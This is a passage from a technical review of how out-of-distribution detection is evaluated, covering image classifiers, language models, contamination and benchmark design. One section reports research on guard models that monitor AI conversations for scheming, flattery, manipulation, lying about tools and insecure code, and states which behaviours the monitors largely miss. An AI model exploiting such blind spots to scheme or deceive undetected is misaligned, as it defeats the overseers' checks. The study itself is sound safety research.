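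In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*, Garg and Wang offer a broader defence, arguing that a network can detect OOD inputs because it has learned a consistent way of dividing up its ID data. They also argue that detection improves as this division generalises better to new ID images, and that the division need not match human categories. To test this, they trained networks on handwritten digits with three kinds of class label and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. Their detector measured the size of the network's internal responses, which tend to be larger for familiar inputs.

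| Class labels used in training | Accuracy on new digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 0.84 |
| Clusters of similar images | 94.2% | 0.93 |
| True digits | 99.5% | 0.97 |

Detection improved with accuracy, as they predicted. But the network trained on random labels still scored 0.84 on detection, even though it classified new digits no better than chance. Much of the separation between digits and clothing therefore did not depend on a division that generalised.

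On CIFAR-10, Garg and Wang first trained a network without class labels, grouped its features into clusters, and then trained a classifier to predict the clusters. Some clusters split a human category, with whole birds in one and only birds' heads in another. With 20 clusters, the detection AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.938 for the best of three networks trained on the true classes. They suggest choosing a number of clusters that gives a small gap between training and test accuracy. This worked as a rough guide, since 20 clusters gave both the smallest gap and the best detection, but 50 clusters gave better detection than 100 despite a larger gap.

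The results support a link between generalisation and detection, and Li and colleagues also found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers usually detect OOD images better. But even when a network generalises well, the signals can fail on OOD classes that resemble the ID classes. The network that failed to detect dogs, for example, had generalised well on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Garg and Wang note that their clusters tend to do worse than true class labels when the OOD data closely resemble the ID data.

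Other recent work attributes the problem to how classifiers compress their features. Late in training, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. With three classes, these points lie in a plane, and much of the variation outside that plane disappears. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that this loss of dimensions is especially severe when all the training images come from one domain, and proposes guiding the network with a second, teacher network. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing classes into tighter clusters harms OOD detection, and that Mahalanobis distance on features from several scales worked better.

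Compression may also explain some failures on inputs that look very unlike the training data. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that compression helps networks separate their own classes but leaves them insensitive to simple geometric structures. This limits the rule that distant data is easy to detect, because an image that any person would find completely different from a photograph of an animal can still be close to one in feature space.

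Finally, a poor score can come from the benchmark rather than the signal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* calls its findings on contamination complementary to those of Li and colleagues. In one case, removing a trained class from the supposed OOD set raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. This correction doesn't apply to the network that missed the dogs, because its training data contained no dogs.

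## Language models, whose training distribution is unknown or very broad

The network that missed the dogs had been trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so anyone could confirm that dogs were new to it. This is rarely possible for a large language model. Developers often keep the training text secret, and even a public collection can be too large to search. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether two families of models had been trained on the paper's test sets. One family, OLMo2, has public training data, but they found it harder to search than they had expected. Two indirect tests for memorised text were inconclusive in most cases.

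The new-class rule has a different problem because it would label every prompt as in-distribution (ID). A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. If we treat this vocabulary as the list of classes, the list always covers the correct answer, because its tokens can spell out any text.

Training also happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of examples, such as conversations, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers. Each stage has its own data and so its own distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that a model may have seen some of the test data in pretraining. A drop in its accuracy then reflects how the test data differs from all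 the training data combined, not just from the fine-tuning data. They call designing a better evaluation for such models an open problem.

### One prompt and several training sets

Suppose a user asks an assistant in Swahili for a knock-knock joke. The developer pretrained the assistant on web text, fine-tuned it on English conversations, and used reinforcement learning on maths problems.

| Stage | Training data | Label of the prompt relative to that stage |
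|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text in many languages | Probably ID |
| Fine-tuning | English conversations, some with jokes | ID by request, OOD by language |
| Reinforcement learning | Maths problems in English | OOD |

Which training stage matters depends on what could go wrong. The model's ability to understand Swahili comes mostly from pretraining, while its politeness and refusals come more from the later stages. Pooling the data from all stages would make the prompt in-distribution, but it would hide that the later stages never trained the model to answer in Swahili.

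Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD (unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name), includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but combining it with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them.

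These flags were correct relative to the guard's fine-tuning data, because the language was new, but they were all false alarms for an operator looking for unsafe conversations. The guard's perfect record does not prove that it can judge Swahili, since the test contained no unsafe Swahili conversations. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance detector, false alarms fell to 7.6%, and the combination caught as many unsafe conversations as before.

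### Perplexity and the base model

Perplexity is the usual substitute for density in text. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Dividing by T corrects for length, since every extra token multiplies the text's total probability by a number below 1. A 20-token text with a probability of 0.1 per token has a total probability of 10⁻²⁰. A 300-token text with a probability of 0.2 per token has a total of about 10⁻²¹⁰, although the model predicted it better.

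*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in the 2023 model Llama 2, with newsgroup posts as ID data and much shorter film-review sentences as OOD data. Total likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.008, because the model assigned a higher likelihood to almost every review than to almost every post.

Dividing the likelihood under the base model, which had only been pretrained, by the likelihood under a version fine-tuned on the ID data raised the AUROC to 1.000. This likelihood ratio uses the base model in place of q, the distribution of OOD inputs. A high ratio means that fine-tuning did little to make the text more probable.

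The invented figures below, for a model fine-tuned on legal documents, show how the ratio and perplexity can disagree. Each text has ten tokens.

| Text | Probability per token, base model | Probability per token, fine-tuned model | Perplexity, fine-tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.001 |
| Recipe | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Advert full of deliberate misspellings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

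The advert is the most unusual text by perplexity but less unusual than the recipe by the ratio, because both models assign it low probability. The same thing seems to have happened with spam text messages, which likelihood alone separated from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.866 for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues suggest that intentional misspellings violate their assumption that OOD text is normal language. The ratio did better on a collection of emails, with an AUROC of 0.991 compared with 0.721 for likelihood alone.

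A label based on the ratio can only describe an input relative to fine-tuning. Because the ratio uses the base model as its baseline, it cannot show whether a text was new to that model.

The ratio can also work poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for maths, using general reading-comprehension questions as OOD data. The ratio for the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.21, worse than chance. Having the model answer each question and computing the ratio for the answer, given the question, raised the AUROC to 0.74. An answer could show that the question was OOD. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the maths model calculated 60% of 50 and answered 30. But for a model fine-tuned on law, the ratio for the answer given the question reached only 0.39 on the same questions, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.91.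 Choosing between these two versions would require testing them on some OOD questions.

Averaging over tokens can also hide the part of a text that matters. If a conversation has 195 tokens with a perplexity of 5 and five with a perplexity of 1,000, its overall perplexity is only 5.7. Feng and colleagues found this kind of dilution when an assistant lied about using a software tool, because only a few tokens were unusual. Perplexity was more useful for detecting flattery, where the unusual words run through the whole reply.

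### Searching the training text

When the training data are public, one can search them for the test problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo2, searching all of its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text. For each test problem, they retrieved the passages with the most similar features. For two of the tests, they then had another language model judge whether a passage was a "semantic duplicate", meaning that it posed the same task or supplied the key insight.

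| Test | Content | What they found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short programming problems | Semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | Competition programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test, in the reinforcement-learning data |
| MuSR | Reasoning problems | None |

A ZebraLogic puzzle could therefore be new to Olmo 3 after fine-tuning but not after reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

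The number of duplicates found depends heavily on how one searches. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the 100 closest passages for each CodeForces problem and found duplicates for 75.9% of problems. Had they checked only the closest passage, they would have found duplicates for 28.4%. Developers normally search for shared strings of text, which misses most semantic duplicates. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing. None of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

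Even a perfect search for copies of an input in the training data would not always show whether the input is OOD. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR problems. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the held-out half. The held-out problems had no copies in the training data but came from the same source as the training examples, so they were ID by the literal definition. Training on the non-duplicate passages most similar to MuSR barely changed accuracy.

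The effect also appeared with a more realistic training set, which contained 500 rewritten MuSR problems and 9,500 ordinary examples. The rewritten problems were four versions of each problem in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the rewritten problems. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the model trained without them fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

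*OODBench* justifies labelling a set of images as OOD by their low overlap with models' training data. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of open models. But the images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so a model trained on none of them has probably been trained on many similar ones.

For closed models, researchers cannot search the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways a test can get into that data, including copied benchmark files, blog posts that explain the solutions, and fine-tuning sets with similar questions. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) notes that there is little reliable evidence of which closed models were trained on which tests. Without known cases, researchers cannot check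 whether a method for detecting contamination works. The 2025 paper found almost no sign of contamination on a test of common-sense questions, which could mean that the models had not been trained on the test or that the method was too weak to detect it.

### Release dates

A test published after a model's training data were collected cannot be in those data. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this the only confirmed distribution shift for large language models.

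The date is good evidence that the exact text is new, but not that it is unusual. A film review written tomorrow will not be in any existing training set, but it will resemble thousands of older reviews. A new programming problem may be an old one reworded, as with the nested list.

*None of the Others* (2025) lists continuing model updates and indirect leaks among the limits of checking release dates. An operator would need a cutoff for each training stage, since a model with old pretraining data may have been fine-tuned recently. An out-of-distribution label can also become outdated. Yu, Liu and colleagues give the example of ObjectNet, whose creators took new photographs so that no model could have seen them. Later training sets may include those photographs.

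### Accuracy drops and the BOSS benchmark

If nobody can inspect the training data, poor performance might seem to reveal what was missing from them. Yuan and colleagues used this idea, together with similarity of meaning, to build BOSS, a benchmark with five language tasks. For each task, they chose one ID dataset and three OOD datasets as follows:

1. Choose a large and varied ID dataset.
2. Average the features of all the texts in each dataset, using a separate model called SimCSE, and compare the averages. Discard candidates that are too similar to the ID dataset.
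3. Train a model on the ID dataset and test it on the candidates.
4. For each source of text, such as films or Twitter, prefer the dataset with the largest drop in accuracy, and take no more than one.

For judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, the in-distribution (ID) dataset was Amazon product reviews. After training on those reviews, the model T5-large was 90.9% accurate on new ones.

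| Candidate | Source | Similarity to Amazon reviews (out of 100) | Accuracy of T5-large | Chosen as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% | No |
| DynaSent | Sentences written to mislead models | 57.3 | 47.4% | Yes |
| Yelp | Product reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% | No |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Twitter | 24.7 | 49.9% | Yes |

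The three chosen datasets are the three with the lowest accuracy, which looks circular. If a dataset counts as OOD because a model does badly on it, the results can't then be used to show that models do badly on OOD data.

One can test this by repeating the selection without the accuracy column. Amazon already represents product reviews, which rules out DSC and Yelp. DynaSent and SemEval are the only candidates from their sources, and SST is chosen over IMDb because it is less similar to Amazon. These are the same three datasets as before, so the accuracy criterion did not change the outcome for this task. Difficulty still affected the selection through DynaSent, which includes sentences that were written specifically to mislead models. Of the six candidates, DynaSent is the second most similar to the Amazon reviews and has the lowest accuracy.

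The choice of datasets still affects what we can conclude from the scores. T5-large averaged 57.5% on the chosen datasets and 92.5% on the rejected ones, so its 33-point drop reflects these three datasets rather than the usual effect of a shift. The comparison also slightly favors the rejected group, since DSC and IMDb contain no neutral texts for a model to get wrong.

An accuracy drop also depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested without any examples, was 11 points less accurate on DynaSent than on Amazon reviews, compared with 44 points for T5-large. In toxic comment detection, T0-3B was right on 10.6% of the ID dataset and 80.9% of one OOD dataset, so labelling by accuracy would swap their ID and OOD labels.

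Drops on different datasets also don't measure one common property. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on seven other datasets during fine-tuning. They removed the part of each score that accuracy on the ID dataset could predict, then checked whether the remaining gains and losses were correlated across datasets. For the same pair of datasets, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. One model averaged 86.0% on one OOD dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

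Yuan and colleagues warn that it is unclear which of their datasets are OOD for large language models, because these models are trained on so much public text. Later work often leaves out this warning. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists BOSS among benchmarks that draw on distributions different from the models' training data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are OOD for the models. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, treats sentences as OOD after changes such as replacing "do" with "doth", although training data drawn from the web almost certainly includes Shakespeare.

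### Wrong answers as OOD

Some recent work uses OOD detection methods without regard to where an input came from. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use them to detect hallucinations, which they define as incorrect answers. Their labels therefore follow the error rule again, applied to a whole written answer.

They treat each token as a choice among classes. Let z be the model's features just before it chooses a token, and let w be the weights that turn those features into the score, or logit, of a given token. They adapted two detectors:

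- NCI measures how closely z, after subtracting the average training features μ, points in the direction of w for the top-ranked token. It also takes the length of w into account.
- fDBD measures how far z would have to move before another token overtook the top-ranked one. For each alternative, this is approximately the difference between the two logits divided by the distance between the two sets of weights. The detector divides the result by the distance from z to μ and averages over the alternatives.

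Both detectors average their scores over all the tokens in an answer, and a low average suggests a mistake. Nobody can compute μ, the average features over the whole training set, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible, which they can calculate from the weights alone. For a small Llama model, this point is zero. The replacement worked better than an average over the same task's training questions, with an AUROC of 0.661 versus 0.628.

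The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. CSQA tests common sense, and the other two test mathematics. For fDBD, the researchers limited the number of alternative tokens where this helped.

| Model and test | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
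| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

The gains over perplexity are consistent, though AQuA has only 254 questions, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance. The detectors still often rank a right answer as more suspect than a wrong one. Liu and colleagues add that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. The labels come from the correct answers and not from the model's features, so the test is not circular.

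The analogy with new classes is loose, because a cat-or-dog classifier cannot give the right answer for an aeroplane, but a language model that gets a sum wrong could have written the right number. The model may make such an error even on a familiar kind of problem. These results are good evidence that the two scores help predict mistakes, but they don't show whether the questions were unlike the training data.

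Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, also label answers as right or wrong but use "out-of-distribution" in its older sense. They trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal features whether its answer would be correct, using labels from GPT-4o. On trivia questions, the AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 with the answer included. In what they call an OOD test, they trained the network on one set of questions and tested it on another. Most of these results, using the question alone, fell between 0.72 and 0.88. This study counts a familiar trivia question as in-distribution even if the model answers it wrongly, whereas Liu and colleagues would want their detector to flag it.

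### Leaving failures out of the training data

To deal with unknown training data, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned guard models on 85,164 conversations chosen to exclude seven kinds of bad behaviour, then tested the guards on those seven. They argue that a guard learns what counts as unsafe mainly from the later stages of training, and don't claim that the behaviours were absent from pretraining.

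A language model checked the labels by looking for each behaviour in a sample of the training conversations. The table compares the results with the share of unsafe conversations that a guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Behaviour | Apparent matches in guard training data | Caught by guard alone | Caught by guard with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
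|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 7.8% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 0.3% | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 2.9% | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 0.4% | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on, but an average of 31.3% across the seven new kinds. Adding both OOD detectors raised that average to 39.2%, but barely helped with the last three kinds.

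Feng and colleagues attribute most of the apparent matches to mistakes by the checking model, but that explanation is less reassuring for controlling behaviour. A rate of 7.8% across the whole training set would be about 6,600 conversations, so hundreds would be real even if nine in ten were mistakes. The training replies came from a model instructed to show chosen levels of harmful intent, so it would be unsurprising if some contained manipulative advice. The guard also caught controlling behaviour nearly as often as the familiar kinds.

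They then fine-tuned guards on six of the seven behaviours and tested each guard on the one left out. The share of conversations caught rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming, and from zero to 1.9% for insecure code. Some of the improvement on scheming came from its similarity to individual behaviours among the six. Guards that had each trained on only one extra behaviour caught 58.4% of the scheming conversations between them. The rest of the gain came from training on all six together.

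## How the choice of label changes evaluation results

Changing only the labelling rule can change a detector's AUROC a great deal. The table below shows the six images given to the cat-or-dog classifier at the start, plus a hairless cat, which it misclassifies as a dog, and a dog half hidden by a sofa, which it classifies correctly. For the original six, confidence is 1 minus the detector score used earlier. All the figures are invented.

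| Image | Confidence | Entropy | OOD if confidence is below 0.7 | OOD if the answer is wrong | OOD if the class is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.98 | 0.10 | ID | ID | ID |
| Wolf | 0.95 | 0.20 | ID | OOD | OOD |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.90 | 0.33 | ID | ID | ID |
| Hairless cat | 0.80 | 0.50 | ID | OOD | ID |
| Drawing of a dog | 0.70 | 0.61 | ID | ID | ID |
| Aeroplane | 0.65 | 0.65 | OOD | OOD | OOD |
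| Blurred cat | 0.60 | 0.67 | OOD | OOD | ID |
| Half-hidden dog | 0.55 | 0.69 | OOD | ID | ID |

When labels are based on confidence, a confidence detector has an AUROC of 1 by definition. This was true of the original six images, and moving the cutoff would not change it. When labels are based on errors, the OOD image has the lower confidence in 9 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.56. When labels are based on new classes, the OOD image has the lower confidence in 5 of 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

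Switching the detector to entropy changes none of these results. With two classes and confidence p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1. Entropy therefore ranks the images in the opposite order to confidence. If a paper labelled images by confidence and tested entropy, its perfect score would follow from the algebra, even though the two signals seem different.

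With three or more classes, the link between confidence and entropy is looser. Probabilities of 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14 give an entropy of 0.79, while 0.68, 0.32 and 0 give 0.63. A confidence cutoff of 0.7 labels the first input ID and the second OOD, but entropy ranks the first as more likely to be OOD. The AUROC of entropy against these labels would probably still be high, mostly because the labels and the entropy are computed from the same probabilities.

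### Partial dependence between label and detector

The labels and the detector can also come from two models trained on the same data. Suppose network A's confidence supplies the labels and network B's confidence is the detector. The test is no longer circular, because B's confidence can differ from A's. But the shared training data may lead both networks to classify a photograph of a wolf as a dog with high confidence, and the test would count this shared mistake as a success.

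How much this matters depends on how closely the networks agree. If their scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and the half of the images that A is less confident about counts as OOD, B's AUROC is

0.5 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2).

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.73 and a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.88, wherever the images came from.

Error labels also depend on the model, but they use the correct answer as well, which is set independently of the model. This is why confidence can perform badly under the error rule, as it does on the eight images.

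For language models, the correct answer is less of a safeguard, because researchers often use an automatic method to decide whether a written answer matches it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examines what happens when that method makes mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically helping any detector. For example, if a tenth of the labels are wrong at random and the two groups are equally large, a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and a true 0.80 becomes 0.74, so the detectors stay in the same order.

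Labelling mistakes are worse when they depend on something the detector also responds to. The paper found that answer length can bias both the correctness labels and the uncertainty scores. Suppose half of all answers are long, half are wrong, and length is unrelated to correctness. If the automatic method fails a fifth of the correct long answers and passes a fifth of the incorrect short ones, a detector that simply flags long answers gets an AUROC of 0.60, when its true AUROC is 0.5.

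### Test images chosen because a model failed on them

A test set can also depend on a model through the choice of images, even if every label is right. ImageNet-O is the clearest case. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* because they wanted harder OOD images than the textures and scenes then in use. They started from the full ImageNet collection, removed the 1,000 ID classes, kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ID class with high confidence, and picked 2,000 clear ones by hand.

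The images in ImageNet-O are labelled by the new-class rule but were selected using one network's confidence. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on ImageNet-O and two other sets of new classes, which shows the effect of this selection. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50 and, in the last column, for a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

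| Detector | iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | OpenImage-O, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Largest logit | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

On the first two sets, ResNet-50's confidence easily beats Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet-O, confidence falls far below chance, as expected for images chosen to make it fail. Mahalanobis distance scores highest there, although it is the weakest of the four detectors on the other two sets. Averaged over all three sets, Mahalanobis distance leads by 0.72 to 0.67, but without ImageNet-O, confidence leads by 0.87 to 0.66. Someone choosing a detector by the three-set average would therefore pick Mahalanobis distance, even though it did worse on both sets that were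 not filtered with ResNet-50.

Hendrycks and colleagues can partly defend their set because the images also fool networks that weren't used to choose them. A DenseNet-121 detected them at close to chance. So the images expose a shared weakness, and the set is useful for studying it. But some of the difficulty seems peculiar to the ResNet-50, since every other classifier that Galil and colleagues tested did better. Newer networks may also have an advantage because they saw such images in pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on the full ImageNet collection.

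Galil and colleagues' tailored tests deal with this by choosing the test classes for every classifier in the same way, using its own confidence. The tests do not allow a fair comparison between confidence and another detector on the same images, because the hardest level would contain the classes that confidence handles worst, which are not necessarily the ones the other detector handles worst.

### Tuning on one kind of outlier

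Many detectors have settings that must be chosen, and some methods, including ODIN, were trained or tuned on the same OOD data later used to test them. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of leak as pervasive.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed an early remedy called OD-test. It uses three datasets instead of two:

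1. Train the classifier, or whatever else the detector needs, on the source dataset.
2. Use a second dataset as example outliers to set the detector's threshold and other parameters.
3. Measure accuracy on held-out source images and a third dataset that the detector has never met, with equal numbers of each.
4. Repeat for all compatible combinations and average the results.

The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, and random noise served as an extra kind of outlier. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the source dataset from the second one was almost perfect on new images from those same two datasets, averaged over 46 pairs. Because it had learned what distinguished those two datasets, its accuracy averaged only 68% over 308 triplets in which the outliers came from a third dataset, where guessing would have given 50%.

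The two-dataset test overstated accuracy more for methods that had more freedom to fit the example outliers. ODIN, which has only a few settings, did best on the larger images, but its average was below 80%.

OD-test is now mainly of historical interest, since its datasets are small and its labels only record where each image came from. Its accuracy scores also don't show whether a detector ranks new outliers badly, or ranks them well but uses a threshold that suited only the outliers used for tuning. In either case, a detector's results on the outliers used for tuning are weak evidence of how it will perform on other kinds.

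### Detectors tested on several kinds of shift

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested whether a detector built for new classes also detects other changes. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet as ID data and labels five kinds of input as OOD: new classes, images altered by an attacker, computer-generated images, corrupted images, and photographs that show two ID classes at once. The table gives AUROCs with the vision transformer. The last column gives results for a separate test, in which the detector has to pick out ordinary ImageNet photographs that the network misclassified.

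| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Corrupted | Two classes | Errors on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

No detector did well on all five shifts, and the authors conclude that detectors reliably find only the kinds of unexpected input that their designers anticipated. Mahalanobis distance over all layers was excellent for corrupted images, nearly useless for errors on ordinary photographs, and much worse than guessing for photographs of two known objects. Combining several scores gave steadier results. For the vision transformer, an ensemble that modelled how eight scores vary together on ID images averaged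 0.84 over the five shifts, compared with 0.78 for the best single detector, though the ensemble was rarely the best on any one shift.

Some of the apparent failures come from the labels. ResNet-50 correctly classified 88.6% of the images from one generator, compared with 74.2% of real ImageNet photographs. Its confidence separated the generated images from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.41, so it was usually more confident about the generated ones. This is a failure if the goal is to detect generated images, but it is roughly how confidence should behave if the goal is to avoid errors, since the error rule would label nearly nine in ten of these images ID.

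BROAD also includes tests that label attacked and corrupted images by error. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that the relative performance of detectors was much the same under both kinds of label, and took this as a sign that the two goals need not conflict. The corrupted images are weak evidence for this, at least for ResNet-50. It misclassified 77% of them on average, so the two kinds of label already agreed on most of them. The error version of the test also left out the corrupted images that the network classified correctly, which are the ones on which the two kinds of label disagree.

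Later studies found that detector rankings also change when the labelling rule stays the same. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors for models that match images with class names. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, every detector accepted more than 80% of OOD images on at least one of 17 ID datasets. Replacing only the model changed which detector performed best in seven of 13 test set-ups.

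One explanation is that detectors use different parts of the same evidence: level, which is how well an image matches its best class name, and sharpness, which is how far that match stands out from the average. A score based on softmax ignores level because it depends only on the differences between logits. This hardly matters on ImageNet, but on a dataset of bird species, where level separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, such a score accepted 23% of OOD images, compared with 2% for the largest logit.

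These changes may be predictable. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that simple scores based on class probabilities were best at catching misclassified images, while the best detectors of OOD images varied with the type of network and the size of the shift. They then trained a predictor on one type of network and applied it to another, using eight measurements of how tightly a network clusters its training features to shortlist good detectors. The predictor used no OOD data from the new network. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, its shortlists cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. The shortfall was calculated for the best detector on each shortlist, so users would still need to do some testing to find it.

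Detector rankings also change with the model and the ID data, so if two papers use different labelling rules and reach different rankings, that does not show that the rule caused the difference. A fair comparison of rules needs the same images, model and detectors.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but an operator has to set a threshold and handle the resulting alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. It then flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct.

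In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, t the share of them that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

With the same detector, 68% of alarms would be correct if a tenth of inputs were OOD, and 95% if half were, as in many benchmarks. AUROC is the same in all three cases. It would also be very high, at 0.99, if the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs followed normal distributions with equal spread.

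A stricter threshold with 1% false alarms would catch about 83 of the 100 OOD inputs and raise 99 false alarms, so 46% of alarms would be right. The looser threshold would catch 12 more OOD inputs but raise 396 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing an OOD input is over 30 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be true for a medical scan but surely isn't for a pet picture.

The labelling rule affects these figures as well. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 624 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, and the detector flagged 200 of those among its 495 alarms on ordinary inputs. Under the error rule, 295 of the 590 total alarms are correct, or 50% instead of 16%. But the detection rate drops from 95% to 41%, because there are now 724 inputs to catch.

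Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise another habit, choosing a new threshold for every OOD test set. A deployed detector has one threshold, and nobody knows which kind of OOD input will come next. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a method that trains a network to preserve distances between inputs. Both used CIFAR-10 as ID data, and each had a single threshold that gave 5% false alarms.

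| Detector and OOD set | AUROC | AUTC (lower is better) | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 0.336 | 4.3% |
| ODIN, LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 0.352 | 11.4% |
| ODIN, SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 0.404 | 50.9% |
| SNGP, Tiny ImageNet | 0.974 | 0.264 | 14.1% |
| SNGP, LSUN | 0.991 | 0.161 | 5.0% |
| SNGP, SVHN | 0.991 | 0.183 | 5.0% |

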